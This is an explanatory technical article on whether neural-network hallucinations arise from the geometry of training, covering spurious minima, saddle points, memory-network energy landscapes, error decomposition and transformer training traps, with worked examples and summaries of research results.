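# Are hallucinations inherent in trained neural networks? Spurious minima and other geometric explanations

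## What hallucinations, loss and minima are

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent, plausible output that is false but presented as fact. The term is mostly used for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For image generators, it means an output unlike anything the true data could contain, such as a hand with eight fingers. Some explanations attribute hallucinations to the geometry of neural networks. Training may end with poor parameter values, or the trained network may have internal states that draw it towards false answers. Words such as "minimum" and "landscape", borrowed from mathematics and physics, do not always have the same meaning in these explanations.

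### A false birthday

In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, who is not widely known. DeepSeek-V3 is an open-source language model with about 600 billion parameters. They told the model to give a date only if it knew it. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, without marking any of them as a guess. All three are wrong, since the true date is in autumn.

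Some researchers treat confidence as essential to hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define it as confident incorrectness and treat "I don't know" as a different behaviour. They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces the term to machine translation, where it instead meant fluent output disconnected from the source sentence. Many authors still separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which the source text cannot confirm. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define both as inaccurate internal modelling of some reference world, in a form the user can observe. These differences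 matter because a theorem about hallucination holds only under the definition it uses.

Kim and colleagues also propose a test that bears on causes. Ask the question again in other words, or with other settings for generating text. If some version brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion; if every version fails and none draws an expression of uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. A story in which a network's internal state slides into the wrong region fits semantic illusions fairly well, since the right answer is there to be missed. It has much less to offer for a fact that the network never stored. (The three birthday attempts repeat one prompt, so they don't settle which kind of error that was.)

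### Parameters and loss

A neural network is a function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, written together as θ. Training changes the parameters but not the architecture, which is the arrangement of the units.

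For any given θ, a language model turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training reduces a number called the loss. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

that is, the average of minus the log of the probability given to the actual next token. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula contains no term for truth. A false sentence in the training text counts exactly as much as a true one of the same length.

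Training in this way on a large body of text is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often with a different objective, such as a score based on human ratings.

### The landscape of training

The loss landscape is the loss seen as a surface over all possible settings of the parameters. One can picture hilly country in which θ is the position and L(θ) is the height, although a real landscape has billions of directions instead of two. Gradient descent moves downhill on it. At each step the training program computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which points in the direction of steepest ascent, and moves a little the other way:

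θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ).

The number η is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, which makes the path noisy.

Plain gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a global minimum, meaning that no setting has a lower loss, or a local minimum, meaning that no small change lowers the loss. A local minimum is spurious if a better setting exists elsewhere. The point may also be a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction. For example, the function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where it rises along x and falls along y. Noise in the steps tends to move training off a saddle point, but a spurious minimum is harder to escape because no nearby setting has a lower loss.

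There is no general guarantee that gradient descent will reach a global minimum when training a neural network. Proofs that it does typically need a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, as Petersen and Zech (2025) explain in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, and the loss of a neural network is typically not convex in its parameters. But a landscape can have many minima without having many bad ones. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, gives a different point in parameter space where the network computes the same function, so a single good solution has a great many equally good copies.

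Curvature distinguishes these cases. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. A point with zero gradient is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle point if some are positive and others negative. For example, x² − y² has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so it has a saddle point at the origin. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around a point, and researchers usually measure it by the largest eigenvalue, λ.

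Sharpness limits the step size that gradient descent can use. On the one-dimensional loss λx²/2, a step of size η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last once η exceeds 2/λ. Roughly the same threshold governs the stability of plain gradient descent on real networks, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). They also report that computing the largest eigenvalue directly takes too much compute for large language models, and that most earlier studies stayed near 10 million parameters. They measure models of up to 7 billion parameters with a proxy that takes less compute, the smallest step along the training direction that increases the loss.

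### The landscape of a finished network

An energy landscape is a different surface. It lies over the states of a network whose weights are fixed, and running the network moves its state downhill. The standard example is the memory network that John Hopfield described in 1982. Its state is a list of units, each +1 or −1, and its energy is

E(x) = −½ Σ W_ij x_i x_j,

where W_ij is the weight between units i and j. The units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input. No update raises the energy, so the state eventually settles in a local minimum. The starting states that lead to the same minimum form its basin. The size of a basin measures how much damage a memory can suffer and still come back, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) puts it.

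Three units are enough to see this work. To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1), set each weight to the product of the two entries it connects: W₁₂ = 1, W₁₃ = −1, W₂₃ = −1. Now start from a damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1), whose energy is 1. The second unit receives a weighted input of 2, flips to +1, and the network has recovered the pattern at energy −3. (The mirror image, (−1, −1, +1), has energy −3 as well, though nobody stored it. That is a spurious state.)

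In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) describe learning as shaping the energy landscape and recall as moving downhill on it. A local minimum of the energy is therefore often a stored memory, which is what the designer wanted, whereas a local minimum of the loss that is not global is a failure of training. Confusing the two makes evidence about one look like evidence about the other. Krotov and colleagues also point out that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, differ from memory networks because they run through a fixed number of steps and then give an output, whether or not their internal state has settled. Saying that a language model "falls into" a false memory is therefore an analogy until someone measures such a motion.

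A trained network is one fixed point θ in parameter space. The model's right answer about Einstein's birthday and its wrong answer about Kalai's come from the same θ, with the same overall loss and the same Hessian, so it makes no sense to say that the true answer is in a good minimum and the false one in a bad minimum. The same θ can even produce three different dates, because chat software usually draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. The loss on a single sentence does have its own curvature, which can vary between sentences, but it is a different surface from the overall loss that training reduced.

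A spurious minimum explains a falsehood only if the same architecture, with different weights, can reach a lower loss on the same data without producing the falsehood.

### Four sources of error

Learning theory has a standard way of dividing a network's shortfall. In the version of Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, the expected loss of a trained network exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor could reach by at most

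approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

Approximation error is the gap in loss between the best predictor of any kind and the best one that the architecture can express. Statistical error is the largest difference, across all networks of that architecture, between loss on the training sample and loss on the whole population of data. Optimisation error is the gap in loss on the training sample between the trained network and the best one available. Statistical error has a factor of 2 because the sample can understate the loss of the trained network and also overstate the loss of a better one.

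These three quantities measure distance from the best possible prediction of text. A model that predicts text perfectly can still state falsehoods, so the training objective is itself a fourth source of hallucination.

Hallucinations can come from the architecture, the data, the optimisation or the objective. A trigram model is limited by its architecture. It predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is not one of those two words. Kalai and colleagues show that if "he" and "she" are equally common, the model errs at least half the time, however well it is trained. The birthday example seems to show a limit of the data. No pattern links a name to a date, so if the training text never gives the date, nothing in it identifies the right answer. Optimisation would be at fault if the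 text gave the date often and the architecture had room for it, yet training stopped at a setting with a higher loss where the date is missing. The objective is at fault when a model faithfully repeats a popular misconception, or when post-training gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

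Spurious minima affect only optimisation error. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines optimisation error as the error that remains when the algorithm finds only a local minimum or some other stationary point. A perfect optimiser would still leave the trigram model's errors, as well as errors about unknowable birthdays and errors that repeat popular misconceptions.

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one. The researchers attribute DeepSeek-V3's mistake to a "poor model", a category that covers both architectures that cannot represent a concept and expressive models that fit it badly. We cannot tell from the wrong count alone which of the two applies to DeepSeek-V3.

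Surveys tend to sort causes by stage instead. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) divides them into data, training and inference (running the finished model). This helps in deciding where to intervene, and it can include random token sampling, which the four sources leave out. But "training" covers both an optimiser that got stuck and an objective that rewarded the wrong thing, and a test of the spurious-minimum explanation has to distinguish the two.

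### What "unavoidable" can mean

The broadest claim covers every computable model, meaning any model that a computer program could implement. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that for each such model there is a computable "ground truth" function that the model fails to match at every stage of its training. They choose this function after the model is fixed. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if it is wrong on at least one input. They extend the result to infinitely many inputs, but these can still be a vanishing share of the questions people ask. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, notes that worst-case theorems of this sort do not estimate how often deployed systems err. Such theorems also don't rule out abstention, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. A system that always abstains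 is useless, but it never states a falsehood.

A narrower claim covers calibrated base models. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often things happen, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *Innovation* (2026) separates existence (the model must hallucinate sometimes) from rate (how often it must). Results about calibrated models can give a rate, which is more informative than a guarantee of at least one mistake. They do not cover every system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed table of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

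Geometric explanations of hallucinations usually need a claim about networks trained by gradient descent. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) proves that spurious local minima exist in certain training problems. For these minima to explain hallucinations, training would also have to end in them from ordinary starting points, and ending there would have to cause the falsehoods.

The table shows what each explanation would establish if it were true. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

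| Explanation | What it concerns | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious minima | Loss over parameters | Errors in networks that gradient descent leaves stuck; unavoidable for gradient descent only if it nearly always gets stuck |
| Sharp minima | Curvature of the loss | A warning sign in trained networks, with no claim that errors are unavoidable |
| Spurious states | Energy over the states of a memory network | A false memory from at least one starting state |
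| Attractor regions | Hidden states of a finished language model | A mechanism for some errors in the models tested |
| Gaps between valid outputs | Generators whose output varies smoothly with their input | At least one invalid output from every such generator that reaches two separate groups of valid outputs |
| Limits of the training data | Probabilities of a base model | A minimum rate of error for calibrated base models, under assumptions about the facts |
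| Limits of computation | Answers of any computable model | At least one mismatch with some ground truth, at no particular rate |

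## Spurious minima: when they exist and when they disappear

Mathematicians have proved that a large class of neural networks have spurious minima. They have also proved that wide networks have no "spurious valleys", a closely related kind of trap, and that gradient descent on very wide networks reaches zero loss. A network with two hidden units is enough to show why these results don't contradict each other.

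### A network that cannot improve

Take three data points, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1. The targets are the values of |x|. The network has two hidden units that use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) as their activation function, which is the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c,

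so there are seven parameters. The loss is the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)² over the three points, where y is the target.

Two units can fit these data perfectly, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. But suppose training starts from w₁ = w₂ = 1, b₁ = b₂ = 10, a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1 and c = 2/3. Each ReLU's input is x + 10, which lies between 9 and 11 on the data, so both units are active at all three points. Their contributions cancel, and the network outputs 2/3 at each point. The errors f(x) − y are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so the mean squared error is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9.

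No small change to the parameters lowers this loss. As long as each parameter moves by less than 1, both units stay active at all three points, and there the network still computes a straight line, sx + k. The loss of such a line is

2/9 + (2/3)s² + (k − 2/3)²,

which is smallest when the line is flat at height 2/3. The starting point is therefore a local minimum with loss 2/9, although other weights would bring the same network to zero. The gradient there is exactly zero, so plain gradient descent never leaves.

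This minimum is one of many. Any setting with both units active on all the data gives the same flat line if a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 0 and a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + c = 2/3. These are two equations in seven unknowns, so the solutions form a five-dimensional surface of equally bad minima. If both biases are very negative, both units output 0 on all the data and only c matters. The best c is again 2/3, and the other six parameters can vary as long as both units stay inactive, which gives a six-dimensional surface of minima.

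### Why nearly every target has them

In *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, Christof and Kowalczyk prove that the same thing happens for every target that is not itself affine, meaning a straight line or its counterpart in more dimensions. Their main theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with one output and at least two units in each hidden layer. It makes these further assumptions:

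- The activation function is continuous, is not a polynomial, and is straight but not flat on some interval, however short.
- The derivative of the loss is non-zero wherever the fit is imperfect.
- A best affine fit exists.

Mean squared error meets the last two conditions. Under the theorem's conditions, a network with p parameters and d inputs has a set of spurious minima of dimension at least p − d − 1, all with the same loss as the best affine fit. For the |x| network, this bound is 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, which matches the count above. For activation functions with a flat piece, such as ReLU, a second theorem gives a set of spurious minima of dimension at least p − 1, all with the same loss as the best constant fit.

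Local minima are easy to find. With suitable biases, every unit operates on the linear piece of its activation function, so the whole network becomes affine and its weights can be set to the best affine fit. It is harder to show that these minima are spurious, meaning that there are always other weights for the same network with a lower loss. Earlier proofs constructed such weights by hand, which works only for simple architectures.

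Christof and Kowalczyk use a general argument instead. They have one unit in each layer compute the best affine fit and the remaining units compute some other function g, which the output layer adds with a small factor s. If no g lowered the loss, the derivative of the loss would be zero in the direction of every g. By the universal approximation theorem, sums of such functions can approximate any continuous function, so the derivative would then be zero in every direction, which the assumption about the loss rules out. In the |x| example, one unit can produce the constant 2/3, and using the other to add s·ReLU(x) changes the loss by about −2s/9.

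The flexibility that lets a network fit curved targets therefore also makes the affine fit a spurious minimum. Networks with only linear activation functions have no spurious minima, but Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) had already shown in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that this property is fragile. For ReLU-like networks with one hidden layer, they constructed infinitely many local minima for almost all practical datasets.

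*On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (Christof, 2020) traces spurious minima to the shape of the set of outputs that a network can produce. It studies squared loss for any approximation method that can scale its outputs up or down and can always improve on guessing zero everywhere. As a toy example, suppose a method can adjust either of two outputs but must leave the other at 0, so that the pairs it can produce form a cross. With targets (1, 0.5), the best pair is (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. The pair (0, 0.5) is a spurious minimum with a squared error of 1, because any small move along its arm of the cross increases the error.

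The cross is also unstable. With targets (1, 1), the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit equally well, and a tiny change in the targets can make either one the better fit. Christof proves that neural networks have this instability whenever there are targets they cannot fit exactly. Two parameter settings can have the same lowest loss and still give wrong outputs on different training examples. The spurious minima can be arbitrarily bad for suitably chosen targets, and penalizing large parameters does not generally remove them.

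It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Christof and Kowalczyk say that their results extend to networks with several outputs and to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, but they leave out the details. Many language models use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which have no exactly straight piece. Christof's earlier paper covers SiLU, but for differentiable functions of this kind, several of its theorems guarantee only that, for some choice of targets, there is a point that is either a saddle point or a spurious minimum.

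### Traps that gradient descent finds

The |x| network got stuck because its starting point was deliberately bad. Training normally starts from small random weights, not biases of 10. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies training from ordinary random starts.

Safran and Shamir used a "teacher" network to generate the targets and trained a "student" network to match it. The teacher adds up the outputs of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The student has the same form, with n units. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the loss is half the squared error averaged over that distribution, so the result does not depend on a particular data sample. When n = k, the student can reach zero loss by copying the teacher. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes up to 20 and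 counted the runs that ended at a spurious minimum.

| Teacher units (k) | Trapped, n = k | Trapped, n = k + 1 | Trapped, n = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

With 20 units in each network, 94% of runs got trapped. This is the strongest evidence that spurious minima can matter in practice, because the starting points were ordinary.

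A run that seems stuck may only be moving slowly, so Safran and Shamir also gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist for n = k at every size from 6 to 20. At each candidate point, they used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to check that the gradient was tiny, every eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly positive, and the loss was well above zero. A Taylor expansion then shows that a true local minimum lies very close by. When the inputs have many dimensions, nearly all randomly chosen teachers of these sizes produce spurious minima.

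The trapped students had learned most of the task. In the six-unit case, five units nearly matched their teacher units, each with a weight of about 0.99 in the right direction. The sixth had a weight of −0.60 instead of 1, so it pointed away from its target, and the other five tilted slightly to compensate. The loss was 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for always predicting the average target. For 20 units, the trapped runs had an average loss of 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for the same baseline. A spurious minimum can therefore leave one component wrong in a network that works well overall.

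Two spare units were enough to remove every spurious minimum in these experiments, although larger networks might need more. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) offers a partial explanation. With no spare units (n = k), the loss is bowl-shaped around the global minima. Adding any spare unit destroys that shape, but in most directions the downhill slope still leads back towards the minimum. The paper proves an optimisation guarantee under this weaker condition.

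### How extra width opens a way out

The |x| network can get from its trap to a perfect fit without its loss ever rising. First, a₁ and a₂ shrink to 0 at the same rate, so the two contributions keep cancelling and the output stays at 2/3. The hidden weights now have no effect on the output, so they can move freely to w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. Finally, both output weights rise from 0 to 1 while c falls from 2/3 to 0. After a fraction t of this last stage, each error is 1 − t times its original size, so the loss is (1 − t)² × 2/9, which falls steadily to zero.

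Plain gradient descent cannot follow this route because the gradient is zero along the flat part at the beginning. Training on one random example at a time does move the parameters, since the errors on single examples are not zero, but the average gradient provides no information about where the parameters can leave the flat part.

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, define a spurious valley as a connected component of the set of parameter settings with loss at or below some level that contains no global minimum. Without spurious valleys, there is a path from any starting point to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. They prove that a network with one hidden layer and a convex loss has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden units as there are data points.

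Petersen and Zech give a proof that generalises the route out of the |x| trap. For M data points, write down each hidden unit's M outputs as a vector. If these vectors span all M dimensions, changing the output weights alone can move the predictions in a straight line towards the best fit, and convexity ensures that the loss does not rise on the way down. Otherwise, some unit is redundant, because its vector is a combination of the others. Transfer its output weight to those others, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and then move the idle unit until it contributes something new. Repeat this until the vectors span all M dimensions. (The |x| network has only two units for three points, but its output bias c does the work of a third.)

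Petersen and Zech introduce this result as showing that spurious local minima do not exist, but their proof rules out only spurious valleys. It is therefore consistent with Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem, which holds at any width because large biases can put any number of units on their straight pieces. A wide ReLU network thus has a continuum of spurious minima but no spurious valleys. As Venturi and colleagues point out, the absence of valleys excludes only strict spurious minima, which have lower loss than every nearby point. ReLU networks with adjustable output weights rarely have strict minima, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. Safran and Shamir removed this freedom by fixing the output weights at 1, and the spurious minima they found are strict.

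The guarantee also weakens when the loss is averaged over a continuous distribution of data instead of a finite sample. Venturi and colleagues prove that, for most common activation functions, some distributions produce spurious valleys at any width. They also prove that these valleys lie at low loss. For ReLU and similar functions, a random starting point very probably has a downhill path to a loss close to the global minimum, and the gap between the two shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

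A path can exist without gradient descent following it, so convergence needs a separate proof. Let r be the list of errors on the data points, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. If training reduces half the sum of squared errors in very small steps, the errors change at the rate

dr/dt = −JJᵀr.

If the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ stays above some λ > 0, the errors shrink at least as fast as exp(−λt), and training reaches zero loss. The |x| trap violates this condition. Small parameter changes keep the three predictions on a straight line, so JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue, and the error vector (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) is a corresponding eigenvector.

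In a sufficiently wide network with random starting weights, JJᵀ is very likely to be safely invertible. The parameters also need to move little enough during training for it to stay invertible. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews proofs that gradient descent finds zero-loss solutions in overparameterised networks, which have many more parameters than data points. These proofs are compatible with the existence of traps because a typical random start is nowhere near one.

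Experiments suggest the same. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard say it is a robust finding that a path of low loss often connects two separately trained networks. If networks often ended in isolated minima, a ridge of high loss should separate two such networks instead. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained on small, standard datasets. Such a path also shows only that the two solutions are about equally good, not that no better one exists.

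Most of these guarantees do not apply to language models. These models usually train on trillions of tokens, far more than they have hidden units and normally more than they have parameters. The theorems about wide networks make it plausible that size helps, but they do not show that a language model reaches a global minimum.

### Saddle points in high dimensions

Another argument for optimism is that a large network's loss can curve in billions of directions, and at a local minimum it cannot curve downwards in any of them. If Hessians were random matrices, almost no point with zero gradient would meet this condition.

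If the entries of a symmetric N×N matrix are independent normal random numbers with mean zero, apart from the symmetry, and the diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others, the chance that both eigenvalues are positive for N = 2 is about 15%. For large N, the chance that all of them are positive falls roughly as exp(−0.275 N²), where the constant is (ln 3)/4. At N = 10 this is about 10⁻¹². If the signs of the eigenvalues were independent, like coin flips, it would be about one in a thousand. The chance is so much smaller because the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another, which makes it very unlikely that they all have the same sign. If the matrix of second derivatives of a network's loss behaves like such a random matrix, nearly every point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point, which noisy training can escape.

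Real Hessians have more structure. For mean squared error on M data points, Petersen and Zech split the Hessian into two parts:

H = (2/M) Σ JᵢJᵢᵀ + (2/M) Σ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ),

where Jᵢ is the column of derivatives of the output for data point i, and rᵢ is the error there. The first part can never have a negative eigenvalue. The second can, but it is proportional to the errors. When the errors are large, the second part can dominate and produce directions that lead down. When they are small, any negative eigenvalue must be small as well. This suggests that high points with zero gradient tend to be saddle points and low ones tend to be minima, so a network that gets stuck probably has a loss close to the best. Researchers have derived a version of this claim from random matrix theory, but under strong assumptions. Petersen and Zech say that it is hard to judge whether those assumptions hold for a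 given problem.

The |x| trap is an exception. Its errors are large, but they cancel exactly, so the second part of the Hessian is zero. Of the seven eigenvalues, two are positive and five are zero. A random matrix would almost surely have no zero eigenvalues, whereas Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard report that most Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks are close to zero and a few are large and positive. They also report that negative eigenvalues are common, which fits the view that saddle points outnumber minima. But we can't tell from a count of all the points with zero gradient which of them training will reach. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with 20 units, the student has 400 parameters, so the random-matrix formula would make minima extremely rare, but 94% of runs ended in one.

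### The worst case

Finding the best weights can be computationally hard even for a very small network. For a single ReLU unit, linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a perfect fit exists. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) reviews results showing that the same question is NP-hard for two units. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. No known method solves every problem in NP in polynomial time.

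*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a network with one hidden layer remains NP-hard even when each input consists of just two numbers. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two inputs and two outputs, deciding whether a perfect fit exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts believe that this is harder than any problem in NP. Some of the datasets contain only rational numbers but require irrational weights for a perfect fit.

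Unlike the theorems about spurious minima, these results apply to every training method. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find the best weights for every dataset. But the proofs rely on datasets built to encode hard problems, and they concern exact solutions. Bertschinger and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out methods that work well in practice, and they cite gradient descent as one that often finds good solutions to such problems.

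Extra hidden units also make it much easier to fit the training data. If there are more hidden units than data points, and no input appears with two different targets, a perfect fit always exists. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that training a ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard in general, but gives a polynomial-time method for fitting the data when the first hidden layer is large enough.

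### Perfect fits that generalise badly

Reaching a global minimum does not guarantee a good model either. A large network can fit the same training data perfectly in many ways, and some of these solutions fail badly on new data. Researchers have found such solutions by training a network to memorise random labels, then using the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the correct labels.

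In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), image classifiers trained in this way reached 100% accuracy on the training data, just as they did from a random start. But their accuracy on new images was lower by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories. The bad solutions lay close to the harmful starting point, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses random batches of data) stopped at the first perfect fit it reached. The gap in accuracy disappeared when training also used three common techniques: altered copies of the training images, momentum in the optimiser, and a penalty on large weights.

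*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports a similar experiment. From a harmful start, the network reached zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy, compared with 76% for full-batch gradient descent from a random start. Ordinary SGD cannot leave such a point because the gradient and its noise are both zero once every example fits perfectly. Randomly changing some labels during training restores the noise, which let the network escape and come within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

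These solutions are global minima of the training loss, not spurious ones, so their optimisation error is zero. The failure is statistical, because the training data do not single out the solution that works on new inputs. If a language model had the same problem, searching for a lower minimum would not fix it.

### From average loss to false statements

All of these theorems concern the average loss, which is a very poor measure of whether a model knows any single fact. Suppose that a person's birthday appears 10 times in 10 trillion tokens of training text, and count the date as one token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of log 365, or about 5.9, each time the date appears, while a model that knows the date has a loss of almost zero. Their average losses differ by about 6 × 10⁻¹², which is far too little to notice during training. A proof that training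 comes close to the global minimum would therefore not show that the model has learned the birthday. If training provably stopped well above the minimum, we still wouldn't know which facts the model was missing, or whether it was missing any.

The spurious minima in Christof and Kowalczyk's theorems are also a poor match for hallucinations. A network at one of these minima can do no better than an affine function, or even a constant. A language model that made the same prediction in every context would produce words at roughly their overall frequencies, so its output would be gibberish, whereas hallucinations are fluent.

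Safran and Shamir's six-unit student is a better candidate, with five units nearly right and one pointing the wrong way. One can imagine a language model that has learned almost everything but gets a particular kind of question wrong because of one faulty component. But the student was a tiny network learning from another tiny network, and adding two spare units removed the problem. None of these theorems shows that a language model trained from an ordinary starting point ends up in such a state, or that the faulty component would produce a confident falsehood instead of a vague or hesitant answer.

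## Whether language-model training gets stuck

Researchers have proved that a very small transformer can get stuck in a spurious minimum, and that ordinary starting weights lead it there. Nobody has shown this for a full-scale language model. The evidence on large models consists mostly of loss measurements, which can't distinguish a stuck model from one that needed more training.

### A transformer that ignores its context

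Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, trained transformers on sequences of 0s and 1s generated by a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. After a 0, the next symbol is 1 with probability p. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 with probability q. In the long run, a fraction p/(p + q) of the symbols are 1s.

Suppose p = q = 0.9. The chain then switches nine times out of ten, and half of all symbols are 1s. A model that has learned the rule gives a switch probability 0.9, so its average loss is

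−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that ignores the context can do no better than give each symbol its overall frequency of 0.5. Its loss is log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

The transformer in the proof has a single layer and tied weights. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. At the end, it scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a second list for that token, called its output weights. Weight tying uses the same list for both, which reduces the number of parameters and is common in language models.

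Makkuva and colleagues prove that this network always has a global minimum at which it predicts with the true switching probabilities. If p + q is greater than 1, it also has a bad local minimum at which it predicts with each symbol's overall frequency. For p = q = 0.9, the loss is 0.693 at the bad minimum and 0.325 at the global minimum. The difference is the mutual information between neighbouring symbols, which measures how much one symbol helps to predict the next.

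We can see where the trap comes from by shrinking the network to one embedding number, e, and one output weight, a. The current symbol then affects the prediction only through the product ae. If ae is positive, the model expects the symbol to repeat, and if it is negative, the model expects a switch. Near zero, with p = q = 0.9, the loss is roughly

0.693 + 0.2ae.

To lower the loss, ae has to be negative. But tied weights mean that a = e, so ae is e², which can't be negative, and the best nearby choice is e = 0. At that point the model ignores its input. When p + q is less than 1, symbols repeat more than chance would suggest, a positive product helps, and the trap at zero disappears. (The full network also has a feed-forward layer that can reverse the sign, which is how it can represent the right answer. Reversing the sign takes a large change in that layer's weights, and a local minimum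 only rules out small ones.)

Training did get stuck with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. The trained network's output weights had shrunk to almost nothing, and it gave a 1 a probability of about 0.38 regardless of what came before. The correct values were 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. The researchers had searched for the best training settings beforehand, so a badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely explanation. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, training always reached the global minimum.

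The trapped p = q = 0.9 model would generate text that repeats a symbol half the time, while the real chain does so only one time in ten, so many of its sequences would look wrong. But it would generate them without any confidence, since it gives every symbol a probability of 0.5. In this respect it resembles the constant fits of Christof and Kowalczyk.

### What removes the trap

Makkuva and colleagues prove that untying the weights turns the bad minimum into a saddle point. If a and e can differ, making one slightly positive and the other slightly negative lowers the loss. In the paper's experiments, untied networks reached the global minimum for every chain reported.

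In experiments, transformers with two or more layers also eventually reached the lowest possible loss, even with tied weights and p + q greater than 1, but there is no proof of this result. The loss first stalled at the level of the one-layer model's bad local minimum and then dropped.

The third remedy is a different starting point. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, noticed that the weight matrices of trained one-layer networks have a very simple structure, which lets two numbers stand in for the whole network. One is the embedding size e, and the other is a feed-forward weight w. The current symbol then affects the prediction through

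e²(1 + 2w|w|).

For p = q = 0.9, the best value of this expression is −log 81, or about −4.39. The bracket must therefore be negative, so w must be below −1/√2, or about −0.71. For example, w = −1 and e = 2.1 give nearly the best value.

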